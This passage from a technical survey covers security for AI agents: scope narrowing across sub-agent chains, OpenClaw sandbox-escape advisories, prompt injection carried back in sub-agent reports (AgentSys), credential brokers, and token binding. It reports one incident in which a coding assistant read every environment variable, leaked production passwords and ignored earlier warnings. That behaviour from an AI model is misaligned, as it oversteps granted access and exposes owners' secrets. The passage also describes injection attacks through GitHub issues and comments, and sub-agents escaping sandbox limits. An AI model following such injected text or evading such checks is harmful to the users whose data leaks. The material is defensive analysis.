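Muruaga proves that the blast radius never increases from one hop to the next. The proof requires a measure that can be compared between hops, so Muruaga defines blast radius more narrowly than OpenAI does, counting the resources an agent can still affect within its budget. The operator gives each resource *r* a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people and systems the resource affects, 40% how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's example, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and a production database 0.88.

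For the agent at position *i* in the chain, let *R*ᵢ be its permitted resources, *β*ᵢ its budget ceiling and *u*ᵢ the amount already used. Its blast radius is:

BRᵢ = { *r* ∈ *R*ᵢ : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ }

The theorem is that BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁, meaning that everything within an agent's blast radius was also within its parent's. The proof has three steps:

1. The scope rule can only remove resources, so *R*ᵢ contains nothing that *R*ᵢ₋₁ lacks.
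2. The ceiling can't rise along the chain, and a sub-agent starts with its parent's usage already counted. The remaining budget, *β*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ, therefore can't rise either.
3. Any resource that is permitted to the sub-agent and fits its remaining budget must also be permitted to the parent and fit the parent's.

The second step fails unless the agents share a running count. Suppose the main agent has a ceiling of 1 and edits two shared documents, which uses 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is enough for a calendar entry but not a customer record. If the harness gives a sub-agent the same ceiling but starts its count at zero, the sub-agent can change the production database. The main agent can then exceed its limit by delegating, even though the sub-agent has no permission that its parent lacks. If the sub-agent's count starts at 0.80 instead, it also has only 0.20 left.

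The theorem covers only a single line of agents, not siblings (sub-agents with the same parent). If a parent has 0.40 left in its budget and starts two sub-agents, each could edit a shared document unless they draw on one running total. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of a parent's active sub-agents add up to no more than the parent has left, and that the system update the total atomically. *L3M* treats each budget as a loan. The harness refuses any loan larger than the parent's balance, and returns the loaned budget to the parent when the sub-agent retires.

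In *L3M*, the harness gives each sub-agent access to its parent's own code branches, even though the parent's stored permissions don't list them. A proof that compared every agent with the stored permissions at the top of the chain would therefore fail one level down, so *L3M* had to extend its theorem to count those branches.

Muruaga tested the APC implementation on 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. The gateway was supposed to allow the action in 23 scenarios and refuse it in the other 76, where agents exceeded their scope, used up a budget, completed a forbidden combination across several hops or acted on expired permissions. It made the expected decision in all 99. Narrowing the scope and signing the new record took a median of 0.015 milliseconds per hop.

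These tests are good evidence that the program follows its rules. They don't show whether an operator would choose sensible roles and scores. Muruaga also wrote both the rules and the test scenarios. No proof checker has verified the theorem, though the argument is short enough to check by hand. The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same at every hop, so a role that permits everything satisfies it.

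According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), another implementation, cA2A, ran its narrowing checks on 5,400 generated delegation chains. It rejected attempts to reuse part of a chain or to join parts of different chains, and verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop.

### Sub-agents that escaped their parents' limits

OpenClaw's advisories show what happens when a harness misses one item on the inheritance list. In the first case, a sandboxed session could start a sub-agent under a different agent's settings, and OpenClaw didn't check whether those settings turned the sandbox off. Since version 2026.3.1, according to GCVE's *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (2026), it rejects the launch if the requester is sandboxed and the sub-agent would not be. The flaw exposed only installations that let a sandboxed agent start an unsandboxed one. That may be why the severity scores range from 5.8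 out of 10 in GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) to 7.7 in OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026).

A day later, an advisory described a flaw in a second way to start a sub-agent, which OpenClaw calls ACP. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25423* (2026) explains that the ordinary launch path made sub-agents inherit the sandbox but the ACP path didn't, so a sandboxed session could start an agent directly on the host computer. OpenClaw now refuses every ACP launch from a sandboxed session and every request for a sandboxed ACP launch. It also no longer suggests ACP to sandboxed agents.

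That fix covered launches through a tool call, but GitLab's *GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg* (2026) reports that a chat command reached the same ACP code without passing the new check. Version 2026.3.7 corrected this. In May, GCVE's *GHSA-Q3JJ-46PQ-826R* (2026) reported that a restricted sub-agent could start an ACP session that didn't inherit the sub-agent's limits on the depth of the chain, the number of sub-agents, which agents it could start or which sessions it could control. OpenClaw now passes on all of these limits.

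The maintainers repaired the same launch mechanism three times in under two months. As with the restriction on session keys, they had applied the rule to each route separately. In APC, a single gateway instead narrows the signed record at every hop.

OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) describes another flaw, this one in the control of agents that were already running. Sub-agents with no sub-agents of their own still had the tool for managing them, and OpenClaw checked their requests against what their parent was allowed to control. A sandboxed sub-agent could therefore stop a sibling or give it new instructions, which the sibling would carry out with its own, broader tools. The sibling was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The fix removes the tool from these sub-agents by default and lets an agent control only the sub-agents below it.

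The last case exposed information without granting extra permission. When a sandboxed session started a sub-agent, OpenClaw could put the workspace's real location on the host computer into the sub-agent's prompt, according to GitLab's *GHSA-6c4r-g249-wv3c* (2026). The sandbox exists partly to hide such details. Miggo's *GHSA 6c4r g249 wv3c* adds that related memory could also be exposed and that the practical impact depends on the configuration. Version 2026.4.26 fixes the flaw, but the advisory doesn't explain what the new version checks.

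A folder's location is only slightly sensitive, but a parent agent can copy anything from its context into a sub-agent's instructions, including a confidential contract. Lee and Lee propose that the owner of shared data set a ceiling on what any sub-agent may obtain, but they acknowledge that the ceiling can't control what a sub-agent learns from its parent. Controlling that information requires labels that stay attached to the data, like those in FLOWSH.

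### What comes back from a sub-agent

A sub-agent's report can also carry an attack back to its parent. Suppose a sub-agent that can only read web pages reads a malicious one. It can't do much harm itself, but the parent that reads its report may be able to send email or make payments. Muruaga's theorem limits the sub-agent's calls, but not the calls the parent makes because of the report. The parent's harness therefore has to treat the report as untrusted input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends checking authority again at every privileged action and never accepting another agent's output as proof of authorization.

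Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, try to limit what the report can contain. Their system, AgentSys, handles each tool call in its own sub-agent, called a worker:

1. Before any tool runs, the main agent lists the fields it expects back and their types, such as a name and an email address, both as text.
2. The tool's raw output goes only to the worker, which has neither the user's request nor the main agent's history.
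3. The worker extracts the requested fields. It may call more tools, but a second model first reviews any call that could change something. This reviewer receives the user's request and a list of earlier calls, without the tools' raw output.
4. If the reviewer refuses, another model deletes passages that look like instructions, and the worker tries again a limited number of times.
5. The main agent receives the fields, and the harness discards the worker's context.

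The order matters because hostile text can't influence a list the main agent wrote before the text arrived. Discarding the context matters because hostile text normally gets a new chance to work on every pass. In tasks with four tool calls and no defense, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the text arrived with the first tool result, 15% with the second and 6% with the third.

Wen and colleagues tested several versions of AgentSys on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

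| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |
| Separate workers only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Reviewer and text cleaning, no separate workers | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Separate workers, with all tool output cleaned | 0.18% | 50.85% |

Keeping raw output away from the main agent provided most of the protection. Cleaning every result stopped slightly more attacks, but it also removed information that the tasks needed. On Agent Security Bench, 4.25% of attacks succeeded against the full system.

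Wen and colleagues also tried attacks designed to defeat AgentSys. A handwritten attack succeeded in 1.43% of cases. One that a model refined automatically succeeded in 2.06% of cases overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent. GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, so the differences between versions are more informative than the rates.

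AgentSys doesn't strictly enforce the expected fields. The paper describes the returned values as validated against the declared list, but the harness accepts any well-formed object in JSON, a common format for structured data. The list is only a "best-effort interface contract" that guides the worker. The handwritten attack tried to exploit this gap by getting an extra field into the result. Rejecting results with unexpected fields or wrong types would take a small addition that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

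Even a strict check would let an instruction through in a text field, such as one meant for a person's name. Codex has the same problem when it processes a table with one sub-agent per row. A developer can require a fixed set of fields, but in OpenAI's example they are all text, including a free-form summary. Numbers and choices from a fixed list, like the severity level that APPA's branch returned, give an attacker much less room to insert instructions.

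### Where narrowing falls short

OAuth, the most common standard for giving applications access to accounts, has an extension that lets a token name both the user and the agents acting for that user. This record of who delegated to whom helps an investigator afterwards, but as Muruaga notes, it doesn't reduce permissions at each step. A token might show that Alice authorized the main agent and that the main agent authorized a helper, yet still let the helper open every file that Alice can open. *Access Control for Agentic AI* proves that delegation can't increase authority, but notes that the proof holds only if the credential carries the actual limits, not just the name of a scope, and the enforcement point can check them.

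Several compromised agents can also combine their permissions. Suppose one sub-agent may read contracts and another may email suppliers. Neither can leak a contract alone, but the first could leave the text in a shared file for the second to email. Muruaga's main threat model assumes that an attacker controls only one agent at a time. If the attacker controls several, the scope rule still guarantees that their combined permissions don't exceed their common parent's. APC's history also catches the forbidden pair of reading and emailing, but only if both agents work in the same session.

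A group of hijacked sub-agents is therefore effectively limited only by the permissions of their common parent. If that parent is a main agent with access to everything, the limit gives little protection, however carefully the main agent divides its access. Operators can give the main agent fewer permissions, but then it has less to delegate.

Tight limits can also stop legitimate work. Muruaga suggests lowering the budget ceiling by 30% at each hop. If the ceiling starts at 1, the first sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.70 and can't access a customer record, which scores 0.72, even if the budget is unused. By the third hop the ceiling is 0.34, too low for a shared document. These defaults are only illustrative, but if an operator adopted them, adding a layer of agents could break a task that used to work.

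AgentSys has a similar problem with information. A main agent exploring an unfamiliar database may not know which fields to request. If it requests too few, it misses information it needs, but requesting more gives hostile text more ways to reach it.

The harness's response to a refusal determines whether the task can continue. In Codex, if a sub-agent needs a new approval and no person is available to give it, the action fails and the parent receives the error. The parent can then do the step itself if it has the permission. If it doesn't, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant from an independent authority, because a parent can't delegate a permission it never had. By default, Codex also stops sub-agents from starting their own sub-agents, which keeps chains short enough for a person to follow.

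## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

An agent that is only allowed to read files can still cause serious harm if one of those files contains a database password. Anyone who gets the password can connect to the database directly, bypassing the gateway that checks the agent's tool calls. Those checks protect the database only if neither the agent nor anyone who hijacks it can get the password.

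### Where secrets usually sit

A coding agent normally runs with the permissions of the developer who started it. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, points out that such an agent can read project files and environment variables and use any token it finds there. A developer would probably ignore a six-month-old token unrelated to the task, but an agent trying to fix a problem may use it.

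| Location | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|
| Environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) | The agent and every program it starts |
| Configuration files | Any program running as the same user, other accounts if the file's permissions allow it, and the public if someone publishes the project |
| Command-line profiles (saved logins for cloud and code-hosting tools) | Any program running as the same user; the agent can also use a login just by running the tool |
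| The model's context | The harness, the model's provider and anyone who can open the session's history |
| Logs and transcripts | Anyone with access to the logging system, for as long as it keeps them |

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell startup file contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and cloud credentials. Another agent kept all its credentials in a configuration file that every account on the machine could read.

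Secrets spread further once they enter the model's context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that an API key pasted into a chat can be copied into the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. Some of those copies may be held by another company. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and test credentials to widely used AI services. Third parties opened some of the addresses and used the cloud credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos also found evidence that attackers had compromised providers and that companies in marketplaces for running models had read customers' prompts without authorization.

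Most tools that agents connect to need credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that when the security company Astrix examined 5,205 open-source MCP servers in 2025, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, which typically keep working until someone replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue tokens with a narrower scope and an expiry time. Instructions for storing keys are often poor too. Netwrix, another security vendor, cites a Trend Micro finding that 48% of 19,402 MCP servers recommended keeping credentials in plain text.

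According to Ganesan, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. Both numbers are small compared with the 28.6 million new secrets of all kinds that GitGuardian found there for 2025. But these figures cover only published files, and an agent can also read private files on the machine it runs on.

Secrets can also leak through a newer kind of file, the instructions that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Radware's *The New .env* examined these files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a developer who checked only the setup guide would have missed it.

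### Passwords saved along with approvals

Claude Code's permanent approvals can also leak credentials. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), choosing "allow always" saves the exact command in a hidden file. If the command contains a password, a developer who publishes the whole project folder publishes the password too.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for secrets leaked by Claude Code. It found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords and API keys (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives a slightly lower total, with 1,122 in the local settings files and 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings and chat transcripts. Because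 a secret can remain in these other places, deleting the current file isn't enough, and the owner has to replace the secret.

Only about 1% of the published settings files contained a secret. Apiiro found more than 104,000 copies of the file, according to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Ars Technica. The report also gives GitGuardian's much larger count of 31,088 distinct secrets in 23,276 repositories, and 5,343 of those secrets were valid when found. The two companies presumably searched for different things, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

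Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full approved command in a project file by default. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to keep the file out of version control, but Claude Code doesn't automatically exclude it at the repository level. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, said the team was considering built-in secret scanning and changes to how permissions work.

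An approval needs to identify the exact command. Storing a digest of the command would do that without keeping the password in readable form, though a short password could still be guessed from the digest. Users would then need another way to see what they had approved.

### How exposed credentials caused incidents

Ganesan collected five cases from 2025 and 2026 in which agents' or developers' credentials were at risk. The cases include researchers' demonstrations and real attacks.

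Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration using the researchers' own repositories. A user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, to look at the open issues in a public repository. An issue written by an outsider led the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish personal details, including a salary, in a public pull request.

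GitHub's MCP server had no bug in this case. The agent had access to the private repositories, although its task needed only the public one. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, and offers a rule that allows only one repository per session. The company sells the software that enforces that rule, but an operator can get much of the same protection from a token limited to one repository.

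In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported on "Comment and Control", a method of hijacking agents through GitHub comments. Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University had shown that it worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub running in GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs. Ganesan attributes the resulting leaks to secrets being in the agents' environment while the agents read text from strangers. Ganesan also lists flaws in coding agents whose safeguards ran inside the agent, where a repository's contents could disable them.

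The other two cases were attacks on the software supply chain. Nx is a widely used tool for building software. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, reports that attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of Nx packages for four hours on August 26, 2025. They got the token through a flaw in an automated GitHub job. The packages searched each machine for secrets and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. Nx now requires manual approval for every release and has adopted trusted publishing, a method provided by npm, the JavaScript package registry.

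GitGuardian (2025) analyzed the uploads and found 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid at the time. In its detailed count, 1,079 uploaded repositories contained at least one secret. Ganesan gives 1,079 as the number of developer machines the secrets came from, and GitGuardian's summary is similar, but the number of machines could differ.

The malware also tried to use AI tools already installed on the machines to search for secrets. On 366 systems where it tried this, only 95 of the tools wrote the requested file. GitGuardian found that some had explicitly refused, but others may have failed for different reasons. The refusals gave limited protection because the malware could search for files by itself.

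Two days later, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories and found 82,901 secrets in the ones it could examine, far more than the first theft had exposed.

A worm called Shai-Hulud went further by spreading itself. It stole npm and GitHub tokens and used them to add itself to packages its victims maintained. Datadog Security Labs found that valid tokens and automated jobs let the attackers expand quickly. Ganesan blames long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reports that a later series of these attacks searched for more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations. One variant could persist through AI coding agents' sessions.

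An agent can leak credentials without an attacker's involvement. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's variables instead and exposed live passwords. Across ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system, and ignored past warnings. A warning in one session does little to prevent a leak in the next if the agent doesn't remember it and the passwords are still there.

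The article is tagged with AI Scout, a NordLayer product. A month earlier, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* that AI Scout lets companies monitor their staff's AI tools and prompts. If NordLayer supplied the account, it would have a commercial interest in the story.

### A brokered request, step by step

A credential broker lets an agent use a service without receiving the key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe one in detail. Suppose an agent needs to send text to an outside AI service that charges by the request:

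1. The agent opens a session with the broker. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so the agent can't claim to be another one.
2. The agent names the service, the operation and the secret it wants to use. It knows the secret only by a label, such as "OPENAI_API_KEY".
3. The broker checks its policy. It can refuse, require further approval, or issue a handle that covers only certain requests, for a limited time and number of uses.
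4. The agent sends the handle and the text. The broker checks that the handle belongs to this session, hasn't expired and isn't part of a replayed message.
5. The broker compares the request with the permitted host, path, size and format. It also rejects any authorization header that the agent has supplied.
6. If everything matches, the broker adds the key and sends the request.
7. The broker removes credentials from the response, returns the rest to the agent and records what happened.

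The broker accepts the handle only from the session that requested it, so the handle isn't a bearer credential. Someone who finds it in a log can't use it from another computer.

CapSeal also covers SSH, a standard way to log in to remote machines and run commands. Many developers let a program borrow their SSH login through a connection that never reveals the key. But a hijacked agent with that connection could log in wherever the key works. CapSeal's broker runs the command for the agent, after checking it against an approved template and verifying the remote machine's identity. Developers who rely on the borrowed connection have to change how they work.

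### Three brokers and the evidence for them

The healthcare company's design puts the broker in a sidecar, a separate container that runs next to the agent's container. The agent sends its requests to a local address. The sidecar adds the right key, forwards the request and returns the response.

Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product, uses what it calls connectors. The operator stores a secret for a service and specifies the service's address. The agent's code names the connector, and the vault adds the secret only to requests for that address.

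| | Healthcare sidecar | CapSeal | Corvic Security Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on a request | Destination, size and rate | Host, operation, path, size and format | Destination |
| Status | Design, with unclear production use | Working prototype | Product in use |
| Evidence | Audit of exposed keys | Scripted attacks and timing tests | 16 checks of the running system |
| Who reports it | An executive in the industry | Its developers | The vendor's staff |

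The row on limits covers what each paper describes or tests, and Corvic's vault may have finer controls.

Maiti, an executive at the healthcare company Commure, writes about "our production fleet", and the paper's abstract presents the architecture as deployed. But a later heading calls the version with all four layers of defense, including the sidecar, the "Target Architecture", so it is safer to treat the sidecar as a design. The audit is good evidence of the problem, since it found real keys in exposed files. Maiti argues from the design that the sidecar eliminates this exposure, because a container can't leak a key it never receives.

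Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two setups that gave the agent its secrets directly. When prompts asked for an API key, both setups revealed it every time and CapSeal never did. None of the systems revealed an SSH key. The tests used fixed prompts and scripts, so the 100% leak rate for API keys doesn't estimate how often agents leak them in practice.

The tests also covered attempts to use a credential outside its permitted scope. None succeeded with CapSeal, but none succeeded in the two setups without a broker either, so the experiment provides no evidence that CapSeal's scope checks prevented misuse, although there are good reasons to expect them to. All three systems completed every legitimate request. In tests against local servers, CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

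Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, tested the company's vault on September 27, 2026. They ran code in the vault's sandbox to look for secrets in environment variables, 12 common file locations and the requests the code had prepared. They also contacted websites that return a copy of whatever they receive, to see whether the vault sent a key to the wrong place. The vault passed all 16 security checks.

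A sandbox with no network connection would also pass most of those checks, so the researchers tested whether an authenticated request worked. It worked with the GitHub connector, even though the code contained no credential. A second connector, for an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. That failure exposed nothing, but the leak checks from the GitHub experiment are stronger evidence because the vault was supplying a working credential there.

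Sixteen checks on one day can't show how often the vault fails. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this and list several things they didn't test, including redirected requests, the encryption of stored secrets and a permitted service that an attacker has taken over. They also didn't try to hijack an agent connected to the vault, which they consider the most useful next experiment.

### What a broker doesn't stop

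A hijacked agent can misuse a token it never sees if a broker makes requests on its behalf. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, a broker holding the same token would have fetched the private files and published them at the agent's request. Limiting the agent to the public repository would have prevented the leak with or without a broker.

Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They rated several threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum score of 25. The score for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, but connectors with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, but the small drop for connectors makes sense because moving a token into a vault doesn't change what the token allows.

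Protecting a key is different from limiting its use. The policies Maiti lists for the sidecar restrict which service receives a request, how large the request is and how often the agent can send one, but an agent that may contact GitHub could still delete a repository if the key permits it. CapSeal can restrict the operation and the format of the request, but somebody has to write those restrictions for each service. Even then, a correctly formatted message to a permitted recipient may contain a confidential contract.

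Responses can also expose secrets to the agent. If the agent requests a configuration file from a code-hosting service, the file may contain a password for an unrelated database. A broker can easily recognize the key it has just used, but it may have no record of that password. Some services also create and return a new key on request. A broker could store the new key and give the agent only a label, but only if it can locate the key in the response.

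Scanning for secrets catches some of these cases. GitHub (2025) scans what its MCP server sends to and receives from public repositories, so that an injected instruction can't easily make an agent paste a token there. These scanners usually look for known formats, such as the characters at the start of a GitHub token, so they are less effective at catching a database password, which can be any string.

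A broker is also of little use if old copies of the secrets remain. The Nx malware searched developers' own files, so adding a broker without deleting the keys in those files would not have stopped it. Operators also have to remove saved logins. Some programs will still need a secret of their own. CapSeal's prototype handles only web requests and SSH commands, so a test program that connects to a database with a password would need a different arrangement.

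Other software on the machine may also be able to use the broker. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems can't reliably establish which process asked for a signature, so it is hard to serve the agent while refusing malware running under the same account. Jin and colleagues rely on the operating system to identify callers. Their guarantees exclude attackers with administrator rights, who could read the keys from the broker's memory.

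Finally, a broker collects many valuable secrets in one place. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure doesn't prove every secret was misused, but the owners had to assume that theirs might be. Ganesan's proposal, which nobody has fully built, would replace stored secrets with keys tied to hardware. Today's brokers usually still store bearer credentials, so an intruder can use copies of them until they expire or someone revokes them.

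## Limiting, binding and revoking credentials

A stolen key does less harm if it expires within minutes, opens only one service and works only for the software that requested it. Many agents use keys with none of these limits. Silverlock notes that companies designed service accounts for long-lived software such as payroll systems, often with broad permissions and keys that people rarely replace. If an agent uses such a key for a short task, the key still works long after the task ends.

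### Ten minutes with one credential

Silverlock's alternative is to give each task its own credential. The table follows one such credential through a single run of the nightly accounts agent, which loses its outside connections before it receives protected figures. The ten-minute limit comes from Silverlock, and the other times are examples.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The scheduler starts the task. The broker exchanges the agent service's broad identity for a credential that covers only this task. |
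| 1 | The harness requests the processor's report and proves that it holds the key tied to the credential. |
| 2 | The Trust Ratchet removes access to the processor and to vendor support. The harness then releases the report to the agent. |
| 5 | The harness renews the credential. The renewal can't restore the removed permissions or extend the ten minutes. |
| 8 | The agent posts its summary and the task ends. |
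| 10 | The task's permissions would have run out even if the agent had still been working. |

The credential identifies the agent, its task and whom it is working for. The harness holds the key, so hostile text can't make the model reveal it.

Silverlock requires the credential to expire no later than the task ends. A fixed expiry time doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may finish early. If the token is valid until minute 10 and the agent finishes at minute 8, someone has to revoke the token to meet the requirement.

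### Exchanging a broad token for a narrower one

The broker can use OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 extension of the OAuth standard that lets a program present a token it already has and request another for a particular purpose. The issuing server can limit the new token to one service, one resource or a smaller scope, so a token for reading the ledgers wouldn't also work for posting messages. How much the new token is limited depends on the server's policy, and a server could copy every permission into it.

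The new token can also record who is acting for whom. If Alice's agent starts a helper, the token names Alice as the subject and the helper as the current actor. It can also name Alice's main agent, inside the actor field, as the previous actor. These names are only a record and don't limit what the helper may do.

OpenAI recommends that companies issue credentials to agents in two stages. When a user assigns work, the company's system creates a task token tied to that user and to the harness, the software running the agent. The harness then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each meant for a specific resource and action. This lets the company refuse a request before the agent has any credential for the service.

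In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post written with Ryan Galluzzo, Fisher (2026) warns that modern protocols don't automatically fix overly broad access. A traditional OAuth scope may cover everything a user can do in an application. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a program request particular actions on particular resources, but only if the service supports that level of detail.

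### Tying a token to a key

Even a narrow token is a bearer credential unless something ties it to its owner. DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is an OAuth extension that does this with a pair of keys:

1. The harness keeps a private key and gives the authorization server the matching public key.
2. The server issues a token tied to the public key.
3. For each request, the harness signs a short proof with the private key and sends it along with the token.
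4. The service checks that the proof matches both the token and the request.

A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce the proof that DPoP requires. Fisher expects DPoP to stop many kinds of token theft, but it doesn't protect against an agent that asks its harness to send a harmful request, because the harness has the key and will sign the proof.

The proof also covers only the request's method (whether it reads or submits data, for example) and address. It doesn't cover the body, the query parameters or a tool's arguments. A $50 payment to a supplier and a $5,000 payment to a stranger can therefore have the same method and address. If faulty software changed the amount after the harness signed the proof, the proof would still be valid. This is one reason Silverlock calls for the harness to freeze the complete request before authorizing it.

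The gap matters for MCP because a server typically receives all its tool calls at one address, with each tool's name and arguments in the body. DPoP can show that the right harness called the server, but the server still has to check the tool name and arguments.

### Company logins and MCP

Many companies have an identity provider, a service through which employees log in to all their work applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025) describes how an application can use this login to reach another company's service. The application presents a signed statement of the user's identity to the identity provider, which can return a grant for the other service. The application then exchanges the grant for an access token.

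According to Ganesan, MCP uses this method to let a company decide in one place which services its agents may reach. But Ganesan points out that the grant depends on the user's login session and carries no evidence about the agent's key or the machine the agent runs on. The grant therefore shows a service that the company approved the connection, but not whether malware has taken over that machine.

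The method is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's OAuth working group backs it, but not the newer proposals for agents. Parecki and colleagues published draft 04 on May 21, 2026, and set it to expire on November 22. IETF drafts last at most six months unless renewed, so the expiry date is little indication of whether companies will keep using the method.

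### Acting as the user or as itself

An agent that uses a person's login can do whatever that person can do, and services may not be able to tell them apart. Fisher argues that this breaks accountability. If an agent approves a payment with an employee's password, the company can't prove whether the employee approved it. Fisher wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

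Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes Claude Tag, a product that puts an agent in a team's Slack channels, where several people may give it instructions. The agent has its own account in each connected system, and an administrator sets its permissions for each channel. In direct messages, it uses the individual user's accounts instead.

| | Agent acts as the user | Agent has its own identity |
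|---|---|---|
| Access rights | The user's, unless the system narrows them | Whatever an administrator grants the agent |
| Main risk in a shared channel | One person's private files reach everyone | People get data through the agent that they can't open themselves |
| What the service's log shows | Possibly only the user | The agent, but not necessarily who asked |
| How to withdraw access | Find and remove each user's connection | Disable the agent's identity |

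Claude Tag allows the second risk by design. A channel member who has no access to a code repository can ask the agent to read it, if the channel's permissions allow it. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary for agents that serve a team. It also makes the agent a potential confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Administrators can avoid the problem by giving each channel only the permissions of its least-privileged member, but this makes the agent less useful to everyone else.

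Silverlock describes the same difficulty with two users. Alice is allowed to see revenue data, but Bob is not. If the agent summarizes a discussion using Alice's data and then answers a question from Bob, it may reveal the figures to him. Limiting the agent to data both users are allowed to see prevents this but withholds data that Alice is entitled to. Stored answers are also dangerous, because the agent may prepare one with Alice's permissions and later give it to Bob. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem.

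Anthropic plans an option that would check the permissions of both the channel and the person asking. This would stop Bob from using the agent to open Alice's files directly. It wouldn't stop him from getting an old summary of those files unless the system also recorded which files the summary came from.

A token that names the user as subject and the agent as actor can preserve accountability without giving the agent a shared team account. This suits work done for one person, but scheduled work for a team may have no single user to name. If the agent also has its own credentials, this approach is close to Fisher's proposal.

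In its February 2026 request for comments, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asks whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. A fixed identity makes it easier to connect an agent's actions over several months, while a separate credential for each task limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. An organization can have both if each task's credential also names the long-term agent.

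### Two proposals for agents with their own identities

OAuth normally requires developers to register an application with each service in advance, which is awkward for an agent that discovers the services it needs while working. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes giving each agent an identity that any service can verify without registration. The agent's provider publishes its keys at a known web address and issues the agent a token tied to the agent's own key.

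AAuth has five modes. In the simplest, the agent signs a request and the service decides what to allow based on the agent's identity. Hardt intends this mode to replace API keys. Some other modes add a "person server", which represents the user, gets their consent and issues further tokens. Services can start with the simplest mode and add the others later.

Hardt requires a signature on every request, just as DPoP requires a proof. The signature on a request to revoke a token must also cover a digest of the body, so changing the token named in the request invalidates the signature.

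The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) addresses the problem of agents sharing a credential. According to Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), employees may create a new agent for each channel or project, but they usually lack the authority to set up its accounts at outside services. Companies therefore give all their agents the same credential, and the services can't tell which agent did what.

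With WAG, an administrator tells a service once to trust the company's issuer on the agent platform. When someone creates an agent, the platform signs a short-lived grant that states the agent's permanent identifier and its properties, such as its team. The agent exchanges the grant for an access token, and the service decides what agents with those properties may do. Nobody has to register the new agent with the service. However, anyone who can create an agent with the right properties can obtain access, so the platform has to control who may assign those properties.

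| | AAuth | WAG |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version described here | Draft 11, September 25, 2026 | Draft 00, August 3, 2026 |
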